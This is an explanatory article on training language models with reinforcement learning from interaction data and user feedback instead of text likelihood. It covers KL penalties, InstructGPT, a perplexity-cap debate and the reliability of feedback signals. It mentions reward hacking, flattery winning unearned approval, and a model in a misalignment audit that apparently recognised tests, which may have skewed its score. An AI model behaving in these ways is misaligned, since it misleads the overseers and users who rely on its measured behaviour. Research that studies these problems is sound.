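# Training Language Models Toward Goals with Interaction Data Instead of Text Likelihood

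## What does it mean to train toward a goal instead of likelihood?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are large neural networks that first learn to predict what people have written. A model trained only this way continues a text roughly as its authors might have. Developers usually want something more specific, such as a correct answer or working code, so they train the model again on some measure of success. Paid raters often supply that measure. It can also come from interaction data, which records what happened when people used the system, such as whether they finished their task or had to correct the reply.

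### Predicting text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a context $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, use the same formula for translation, summarization and dialogue:

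$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Maximum likelihood training adjusts $\theta$ so that the text in a corpus gets the highest possible probability. In practice the training program minimizes the average negative log-probability over the corpus's $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$:

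$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the sum the most. Perplexity is $\exp(L)$ on held-out text, which the model did not see in training, and lower values are better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens.

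Maximum likelihood training is a form of imitation. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most language model training is imitation, including supervised fine-tuning, where developers apply the same loss to a smaller set of good examples. They say maximum likelihood dominates because it is simple and easy to scale.

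The likelihood loss does not measure whether a text is true or useful. In *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, Levine gives the example of a math problem, where a right answer is likelier than a wrong one only because people typed fewer wrong ones. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) consider a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but a model that imitated people faithfully would assert it in half of its answers, which nobody wants.

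### Choosing replies

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, starts from the same network and reads its output differently. The model becomes a policy, a chooser of replies, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it chooses reply $y$. A reward $r(x, y)$ is a number for how well the reply served the chosen goal. The aim is to make the expected reward as high as possible:

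$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x, y) \right]$$

The contexts $x$ still come from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, but the replies now come from the model itself. Training repeats a loop in which the model samples a reply, a person or a program scores it, and the training program raises the log-probability of replies that scored above average and lowers that of replies that scored below. This procedure is called the policy gradient, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets it out in full. Maximum likelihood training also raises log-probabilities, but for text that somebody else wrote, and it weights every token equally.

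The loop would make no progress if it started with an untrained model. Kreutzer and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows $30{,}000^{100}$ possible replies of 100 tokens. Almost all of these are gibberish, so the model is first trained on text to confine the search to replies that make sense.

People cannot score every reply that the loop produces either, so developers commonly train a reward model, which predicts the feedback a reply would get. Its predictions contain errors, and a policy that maximizes them without restraint can end up exploiting the errors. That is one form of reward hacking: raising the measured reward without serving the goal behind it. The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model as it stood before this stage:

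$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ r(x, y) \right] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \mathrm{KL}\!\left( \pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \right) \right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \left( \pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \right)$ over replies drawn from $\pi$, and the number $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. Typical implementations divide the penalty among the tokens of a reply and add the reward at the end, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) traces the method's use in language models to 2017 work by Jaques and colleagues, who called it "conservative fine-tuning."

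This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad \text{where} \quad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} e^{r(x, y')/\beta} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

For a single context $x$, the objective rearranges into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So the best policy is $\pi^*$.

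The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this a tilt toward high-reward responses. A large $\beta$ makes the tilt slight. Because the formula multiplies, a response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

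Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly for a real model because it sums over all possible outputs. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that it cancels in a comparison of two replies to the same context, so they could train a policy directly on people's preferences between pairs of replies, without a separate reward model.

### A support desk with two replies

Suppose a support desk has 1,000 transcripts about one problem. Staff gave reply A in 900 of them and reply B in 100. Reply A solved the problem 270 times (30%), and reply B solved it 60 times (60%).

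A perfect imitator gives A and B in the staff's proportions and solves $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.33$, or 33% of problems. A policy that aims at solved problems always gives B and solves 60%. With the staff as the reference model and the true success rates as the reward, the formula for the optimum fills in everything between them:

| $\beta$ | Share of reply B | Problems solved | Perplexity on the staff's replies |
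|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 10% | 33% | 1.38 |
| 1 | 13% | 34% | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 51% | 2.98 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 59% | 31 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 100% | 60% | infinite |

The last column treats each reply as a single token. The policy that solves the most problems is also the worst possible predictor of the transcripts, because it gives no probability at all to what the staff did nine times in ten. (Whether anything like this happens with real models is a matter for experiment.)

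To find the better policy, the training program needs the outcomes as well as the replies. Suppose staff at another desk gave the same two replies in the same proportions, but there A solves 60% of problems and B solves 30%. Maximum likelihood training on the replies would produce the same model for both desks, even though they need different policies. A customer's closing "thanks, that fixed it" would help distinguish the desks, but then the text includes the outcome, and a person or program has to identify it as one.

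Imitating only the successes helps only a little. The desk has 330 solved transcripts, and B appears in 60 of them, so a model trained on those alone gives B 18% of the time and solves about 35% of problems. It still gives reply A most of the time because staff used A so often. The desk needs to know how often each reply solved the problem when staff used it.

Even then, the rates can mislead. If staff used B only for the easy cases, its 60% success rate is a poor guide to how it would do on the rest. Rates based on only a few trials are also unreliable. Suppose staff also tried a reply C twice, and the problem went away both times. C now has an estimated success rate of 100%, and a policy that maximizes the estimates with no penalty gives C to everyone. With $\beta$ at 0.2, C goes to about 5% of customers, but the penalty also holds back B, whose share rises only to about a third.

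### One reply or many, live or logged

At the support desk, the model replies once and the outcome follows. The data show how that reply turned out, but not how a different reply would have. This is called bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine.

Many conversations take several turns, and a reply can matter mostly for what it makes possible later. A clarifying question solves nothing by itself. The objective then adds up rewards over the whole conversation:

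$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi} \left[ \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

The state $s_t$ is the conversation so far, the action $a_t$ is the model's next reply, $\tau$ is the full sequence of both up to the final turn $H$, and $p_\pi$ is the distribution of such sequences under the policy. The discount $\gamma \le 1$ can make later rewards count for less. Levine describes a friendly support agent who calms an angry customer and then gets the technical answer wrong. A method that imitates only successful conversations would discard that transcript. The hope is that a method that values each step separately could combine the calming part with a colleague's technical fix, and so solve a case that neither agent solved. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, observe that reinforcement learning is widely used for single-turn tasks, but methods that learn such step-by-step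 values from stored conversations have been hard to scale to large models.

In online learning, the model keeps producing new replies during training and gets feedback on them. In offline learning, the model learns only from a fixed interaction log, which records contexts, replies and the feedback that followed. The model or people that produced the logged replies are called the logging policy, which at the support desk is the staff.

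Whether data is on-policy or off-policy is a separate question. Replies from the current version of the model are on-policy, and all others are off-policy. An online learner can use both. Levine and colleagues describe the common arrangement in which a system keeps collecting experience while also training on stored experience from its earlier versions. An offline learner cannot keep its data on-policy, because even a log that the model itself produced becomes off-policy as soon as training changes the model.

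Companies have good reason to work offline. Kreutzer and colleagues call it too risky to update a deployed system directly on user feedback, since some of it is hostile and some is easy to misread. With a log, engineers can clean the data and test the new model before anyone uses it. But they give up control over which replies get tried. Production systems tend to show only their single most likely output, and if the support staff had always given A, the log would hold nothing about B. Importance weighting can correct for replies that the logging policy rarely chose, but not for those it never chose. This is a problem of coverage, the degree to which a log contains the replies that a new policy would give.

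### A short history

In the late 1990s, researchers working on telephone systems began to treat dialogue as a decision problem. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) gave a general formulation in which a dialogue system has states and actions, and its designer can find a strategy by optimizing an explicit objective.

In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (2011, first published in 2002), Singh, Litman and colleagues tried this on NJFun, a phone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey. In 42 kinds of situation, the system had two sensible options, such as confirming what it had heard or moving on. It chose between them at random during 311 training calls by 54 AT&T employees, so that the log would cover both options well. The reward was 1 if the system searched its database for exactly the activity, place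 and time in the caller's assigned task, and −1 otherwise. The researchers used the log to compute the best of $2^{42}$ policies, then tested it with 21 new callers. Task completion rose from 52% to 64%, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the callers' own ratings did not change significantly. Completion rose from 46% to 69% on the last four of each caller's six tasks but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two, a drop that could be chance.

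In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2011, originally published in 2000), Walker did something similar with 219 calls to an email reader. Walker doubted that satisfaction, task completion or effort alone would be an adequate reward, so she estimated from data how to combine such measures.

In the 2010s researchers turned to machine translation, at first with simulated users. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used feedback from real users of the shopping site eBay. Training on 148,000 star ratings brought no significant improvement because the ratings were too unreliable, but training on clicks on search results did help. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) improved a translation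 system with careful ratings of just 800 translations.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to optimize the fine-tuned model against it. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released later that year, made the approach famous.

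InstructGPT's last stage was online only with respect to the reward model. The policy kept producing new replies, but the reward model scored them based on judgments people had already made, mostly about the outputs of earlier models. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, but the contractors made the judgments, and the reward did not depend on whether the customers got what they needed.

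## Why is predicting text well not the same as serving people well?

InstructGPT suggested that a model can become far more useful without becoming a better predictor of text. Researchers already had theoretical reasons to expect this. It is harder to determine how much of a model's usefulness comes from predicting text and how much comes from training on results. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published internal figures that help to answer this question.

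### The trouble with likelihood

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be how often people give reply $y$ in context $x$. The expected loss of a model $\pi$ on those replies splits into two parts:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p \,\|\, \pi\right)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ reflects how varied people's replies are, and training can't reduce it. The KL divergence reaches zero only when the model gives each reply exactly as often as people do, so more data and a larger network bring the model closer to what people write, including their mistakes. Because this divergence averages over people's replies (the KL penalty averages over the model's own), a model that never gives some common reply has an infinite loss, even if that reply is wrong.

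Prompting helps somewhat because the model learns a different distribution of text for each context. For example, a request that begins "I am an expert Python coder" tends to get better code. Levine mentions this trick but considers the model's sensitivity to context a weakness, because the model also picks up the prompt's tone and biases.

Another problem is that the loss counts every token equally, regardless of its consequences. For example, a 100-token reply might tell a patient how to take a drug, with a single token for the dose. Model A gives each of the 99 ordinary tokens a probability of 0.52 and the correct dose a probability of 0.1. Model B gives the ordinary tokens 0.50 and the correct dose 0.9. A is the better predictor, with a total loss of 67.0 against 68.7 and a perplexity of 1.96 against 1.99, because its small advantage on the 99 ordinary tokens outweighs its large disadvantage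 on the dose. But when sampled, A gets the dose wrong nine times in ten, which could hurt the patient.

Those numbers are invented, but Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) make the same complaint in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, which helped establish the use of human feedback to train language models. They note that maximum likelihood does not distinguish between making up a fact and choosing one synonym over another. They also describe a problem that arises only when the model is used. During training it always continues text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead it into contexts unlike any it has seen.

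Even when a question has one right answer, a lower loss does not guarantee that the model will choose better. Suppose further training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.30 to 0.35 and the probability of a popular wrong answer from 0.25 to 0.40. The loss on the right answer falls, but the model's top choice changes from the right answer to the wrong one.

All this would matter less if the objective included success, but Levine complains that it does not. The model has to spend as much effort on making an answer look like a person's as on making it correct. Levine compares this to an architect so busy with authentic Greco-Roman columns that nobody checks whether the building will stand.

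### A model of people

Sergey Levine, who studies reinforcement learning and robotics at the University of California, Berkeley, says a language model "models people," or more literally, which buttons they press at a keyboard. Predicting keystrokes is a poor specification for an assistant. But a good predictor of human behavior is very useful to a system that has to deal with humans, so Levine does not conclude that language models are a dead end.

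Levine therefore proposes using reinforcement learning to supply the goal and the language model to supply knowledge of how people react. A system could use the model to simulate what a person would say next and plan its replies around that. Or it could start from the model's internal representations and learn to estimate how well a conversation is likely to end. For example, a customer's mood helps predict what the customer will type, so a good predictor probably already represents it. A system that starts from that representation should need fewer conversations to learn that calm customers put up with longer troubleshooting.

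Levine distinguishes preferences from intentions. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Levine observed that it gave compelling answers but almost never asked a clarifying question. Its developers had trained it to produce outputs that people prefer. A system that treats each reply as a step toward an end might ask the question, because the answer would make it more likely to succeed later. Recommendation engines already learn from modest ends, since they use clicks and nobody tells them which items are better. Levine's more ambitious example is a tutor rewarded for the student's score on an exam taken after the lesson.

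Training on raters' preferences overlaps with training on outcomes, because raters can judge whole conversations and people also prefer outcomes such as a student passing an exam. In practice, the difference is that a rater reads a reply and guesses whether it would help, while an exam result comes after the help has worked or failed.

Levine and colleagues showed in a small experiment that changing the goal can change what an agent learns from the same data. They trained an agent to work out which picture its partner could see by asking questions about it. They trained three versions on the same dialogues, each with a different reward. The first earned points for questions that led to the right picture. The second also lost points for questions that got a yes or no, and the third lost points for questions that got any uninformative answer, including "I don't know." The three versions asked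 different kinds of questions. Maximum likelihood training on those dialogues has only one target, so a developer who wanted different questions would have to find different dialogues.

Levine acknowledged that much of what matters in a conversation stays in the speakers' heads, and that it was unclear how much pretraining would reduce the amount of data reinforcement learning needs. Levine also warned that the same methods could produce very persuasive bots. The essay's argument about objectives still holds up, but only experiments can show whether the objective makes a large practical difference.

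### Two experiments at OpenAI

Stiennon and colleagues chose summarization, a task with plenty of human-written examples to imitate. Users of the discussion site Reddit often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR." The researchers collected about 120,000 such posts and fine-tuned models of several sizes to imitate the summaries. They then paid labelers to compare roughly 65,000 pairs of summaries and used the choices to train the models further, with the reward-model method that OpenAI later applied to InstructGPT.

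Labelers compared each model's summary with the one the post's author had written. They preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback, and 43% of the time for an imitation model ten times larger. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) A perfect imitator of the authors should score about 50%, since its summaries would be as good as theirs on average. The larger model came fairly close to that level, but the smaller feedback-trained model exceeded it.

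Some of the gain came from length, because the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries and labelers tend to prefer those. After the researchers adjusted for length, labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit posters' own roughly 65% of the time, down about five points. The models also summarized news articles well, although all the feedback had been about Reddit posts, so what they had learned was not specific to Reddit.

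InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues trained it on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, 33,000 with rankings and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Contractors preferred the answers of even the small InstructGPT to those of a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only what is in the input, the InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

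Not all of this gain came from changing the objective. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few examples of good answers, the preference for InstructGPT fell from 85% to 71%. So part of GPT-3's problem was that a bare request didn't indicate that it should act as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning on the contractors' example answers improved the results further, and this is still maximum likelihood training, but on better text. Reinforcement learning then improved on the fine-tuned model. The summarization experiment is clearer evidence for the effect of the objective, because the models trained to imitate summaries had already learned from the right kind of text.

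InstructGPT's supervised stage made 16 passes over the example answers. After the first pass, the loss on held-out answers began to rise, meaning the model was getting worse at predicting what the contractors would write. That is normally a reason to stop training, but the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the replies kept improving. A plausible explanation is that the model grew overconfident about particular wordings, which raises the loss a great deal without making the replies worse.

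In both experiments the judges were paid labelers, and the models had been trained on the same kind of judgments. The labelers preferred models optimized for labeler preferences over models trained by imitation, by a wide margin.

### The case for prediction

Both experiments started with models that had already learned from a vast amount of text, and many AI researchers think most of the models' ability comes from this training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that the many methods behind modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a predictor on a very large corpus.

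Pachocki also calls the predictor a compressor, and the two are mathematically equivalent. If a model gives a text probability $p$, a program can use the model to store the text in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better prediction means smaller files. Prediction is linked to intelligence because some text is hard to predict without understanding it. A model that gives high probability to the correct last line of a long calculation must have some way of working out the result. Representing anger helps a model predict how an angry customer will respond to an apology. The objective doesn't reward success, as Levine says, but many of the skills competent people have are useful for predicting what they write.

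Pachocki backed this with data that labs rarely release. OpenAI measured the log-perplexity of its base models (before reinforcement learning) on internal code held out of training. The evaluation organization METR examined the results for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. It was 0.904 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. That is a fall in perplexity from about 2.47 to 2.14, over two years in which models became much more capable.

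Better prediction also seems to make models more capable without extra deliberation. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) reported that as pretraining improved, OpenAI's models became "much smarter" even when they did not write out their reasoning before answering. Pachocki also described reinforcement learning from human feedback as key to the early assistants, so the claim is about where the models' ability comes from, not that prediction is enough by itself.

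Raschka (2026) similarly says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, notes that OpenAI's chart shows next-token prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate.

### What the loss leaves out

Pachocki published the figures to support a proposal that AI companies agree on perplexity limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity would suit this purpose because it reflects many abilities in a single number and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But the limits would work only if perplexity tracks what a model can do, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that it does so only in part.

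Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be. But it measures the model before the training stage that teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Kaplan compared several models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

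| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can only be compared within a company. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores 12 points below o3. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually sets a minimum for its abilities but not a maximum.

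The o1 and o3 models were also trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught them to reason at length before answering. They use more computation on each answer, so the table does not separate the effect of training from the effect of thinking time. Still, the extra computation helps because training taught the models to use it.

The pattern goes beyond these few models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, finds in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score began to rise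 90% faster in April 2024, and that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing fits Kaplan's account, though many other things changed in those years.

In 2026, by contrast, loss began to fall several times faster, but the rise in OpenAI's capability scores did not speed up as much, according to 机器之心's report on METR's analysis. So the same improvement in prediction does not always produce the same gain in capability.

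Some of this may be measurement error. Mowshowitz notes that the held-out sample was small and that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter a per-token score. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code could exaggerate their progress. These problems do little to explain why GPT-4o and o3 have very different scores despite practically the same loss.

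### How fast do models improve at the same perplexity?

The table offers a few striking cases, and one could suspect Kaplan of choosing them well. A more systematic estimate comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with sizes from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov, who did the work at the research group Aether, measured the perplexity of each base model on text written after all the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences between tokenizers. The next step was to fit a simple equation:

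$$\text{capability score} \approx a + b \cdot (\text{log-perplexity of the base model}) + c \cdot (\text{release date})$$

The yearly improvement among models whose base models predict text equally well, $c$, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by about 13.3 points a year. Models at a fixed perplexity therefore improved about half as fast as the frontier (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%).

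The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores. The result hardly changes when web text or miscellaneous text replaces code, which resolves part of Ord's objection, at least for open models. Restricting the sample, for instance to one company's models, can change the estimate more, but 52% remains within the error bars of every such variant.

Ivanov cautions that the trend may not hold for the leading companies' private models. It is even less certain to hold under a cap on perplexity, because developers would then put all their effort into the remaining ways to make progress. If it does hold, a cap could at best halve the pace of progress.

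The estimate could overstate what reinforcement learning contributed, because the release date stands in for everything except the base model's perplexity that changed over those 18 months. Besides better reinforcement learning, that includes longer reasoning, imitation of stronger models' outputs and perhaps some training aimed at the benchmarks themselves. The estimate could also understate the contribution, because it leaves out the kind of jump that separates GPT-4o from o1, as all 19 models were already reasoning models. About half is a reasonable figure for how much recent progress at the open frontier did not need better prediction, but not for how much any one method contributed.

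### Where likelihood stops

A good predictor is still needed. Kaplan argues against capping only pretraining, because companies would respond by putting small base models through very heavy reinforcement learning. Anthropic ran an automated audit for misaligned behavior on four Claude models that went through its later training at the same time. 机器之心 reports that scores, where lower is better, fell with each stronger base model, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan interprets this to mean that stronger base models generalize better from training in good behavior, while intense reinforcement learning amplifies any flaw in how developers set the reward. The evidence is preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the model that most often showed signs of recognizing a test, which could have made its score misleadingly low.

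InstructGPT had already provided a reason to keep likelihood in the training objective. Its reinforcement learning stage made the model worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues found that they could reverse most of this decline by adding a likelihood term on ordinary pretraining text to the objective. They therefore trained the final model both to match people's preferences and to predict internet text.

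Likelihood is useful as the first training objective and as a stabilizer afterwards. Training on it gives the model its knowledge, a sense of how people behave and a manageable range of sensible replies. It is a bad final objective because, within that range, it favors the replies people give most often, which may not be the ones that work. It is also a poor target for judging a company. Ivanov points out that a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be arbitrarily capable, and Kaplan notes that a lab could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers do not pay for a low loss.

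Customers do pay for help, but the capability scores in the 2026 exchange don't measure that either, because they come from benchmarks. Much of the reinforcement learning behind the recent gains used problems with answers that a program can check. Those gains are strong evidence for training on results, but much weaker evidence for training on what happens to users, where the result is often missing from the record. For example, Levine's tutor would need the student's exam score, which isn't in the lesson transcript because the exam comes later.

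## Which user signals show that a reply worked?

Without a record of the result, a company has to look in its logs for user behavior that might indicate success. Some kinds of behavior are much better evidence than others.

| Signal | What the log records | When it arrives | Who gives it | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | A score from 1 to 5 | Within seconds | The few who bother | Scoring habits, opinion of the product |
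| Thumbs and emoji | A click for or against one reply | Within seconds | The few who bother | Strong feelings, flattery |
| Next message | Thanks, complaints, repeated requests | Seconds to minutes | Anyone who carries on | Temperament, changes of mind |
| Edits | The model's text and the user's version | Minutes | People who use the text | Personal style, patience |
| Copying or keeping | Whether the user took the text and left it in place | Seconds to days | People who use the text | How long or obvious the text was |
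| Task completion | A purchase, a booking, an exam score | Minutes to months | People whose task leaves a record | Difficulty, skill, price |
| Return visits | Whether the user came back | Days to months | Everyone | Habit, need, alternatives |

### Star ratings

On eBay's Spanish site, shoppers who hovered over a machine-translated product title saw the English original and could rate the translation. Kreutzer and colleagues had three bilingual annotators rate 1,000 of the same titles and found almost no correlation between their ratings and the shoppers' (−0.05). Three other annotators checked 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and agreed with 42% of them. One title, for a packet of bean seeds, averaged 4.66 stars from the annotators and 1 from shoppers.

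The shoppers may have been rating the picture, the product or the whole transaction rather than the translation. The titles were also hard to judge because many were just strings of keywords, and even the annotators barely agreed with one another. A translation model trained on the ratings scored 28.19 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. It got the same score when trained on randomized ratings, and had scored 28.38 before either round of training.

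The five-point scale may not have been the problem. In a more careful study, Kreutzer and colleagues recruited university students who knew German and English to judge 800 translations. Sixteen rated the translations one at a time, and 14 chose between them in pairs. The researchers repeated some translations to also check whether each student was consistent. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

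| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among all raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After adjusting for each rater's scoring habits | 0.28 | not possible |
| Among only the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| Average consistency of a rater with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

A later overview by Kreutzer and colleagues cites the agreement scores, 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, as evidence against the common belief that people find comparisons easier. But those scores come from 13 selected students, and the researchers used a different cutoff for each task. Among all the students, agreement was nearly equal on the two tasks. The safer conclusion is that ratings can be about as reliable as comparisons, and that their reliability depends heavily on who gives them.

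The students' ratings were good enough to train a reward model that raised a translation system's BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1. A reward model trained on the pairwise choices raised it to 27.8. Dropping the inconsistent raters brought no further gain. These students had instructions and a single task, and the researchers averaged many students' ratings for each translation. eBay had only about two ratings per title, from people who were trying to shop.

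### Thumbs and the people who click them

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is easier to give than a star rating, but few people give one. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 Google developers who used an in-house coding assistant for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, found just 65 dislikes in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant. Complaints about recommended videos are similarly rare. According to *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025), 60% of users reported at most one video in every 1,000 they saw. Rating a reply interrupts people's work and doesn't help them finish it. (Emoji reactions, such as the hearts Meta has used, require about as much effort.)

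Ratings can also overrepresent certain replies and users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns that users may be more likely to rate replies that were notably helpful or notably bad. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), which covers recommendation feeds, says that explicit feedback tends to overrepresent expressive people.

This can distort even a simple approval rate. Let $p$ be the share of replies that satisfy the user, $a$ the chance that a satisfied user clicks thumbs-up, and $b$ the chance that a dissatisfied one clicks thumbs-down. If nobody clicks the wrong thumb, the approval rate is

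$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

Suppose a model satisfies 80% of users, and that 1% of satisfied users click to approve while 5% of dissatisfied users click to disapprove. Its approval rate is then 44%. If a friendlier tone doubles the satisfied users' click rate to 2%, the approval rate rises to 62%, although the model satisfies no more users than before. Collecting more clicks would make both estimates more precise, but they would still understate the true satisfaction rate of 80%. Flattery can also win approval that a reply doesn't deserve.

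Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are still informative. Hong and colleagues trained a reward model on about 17,000 replies with explicit feedback, half of it negative. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad replies, it predicted the user's reaction correctly 77% of the time. The best general-purpose model scored 75%, but it identified only 62% of the bad replies, compared with 72% for the trained model. Many of the bad replies were long-winded or insensitive rather than wrong, and general-purpose models tended to miss those problems.

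A large company can also gather enough data on rare events. At the rate in that study, collecting the 8,559 negative examples would take about five million sessions, which is feasible only for a popular assistant.

### What people type next

People who don't click often react in words. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for unprompted feedback in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with 25 language models. One of them read 300 conversations of more than one turn and discarded those that were offensive or not in English. Of the 223 left, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in all:

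- 37 users' messages repeated or rephrased the request.
- 24 asked for clarification.
- 18 pointed out an error and said how to fix it.
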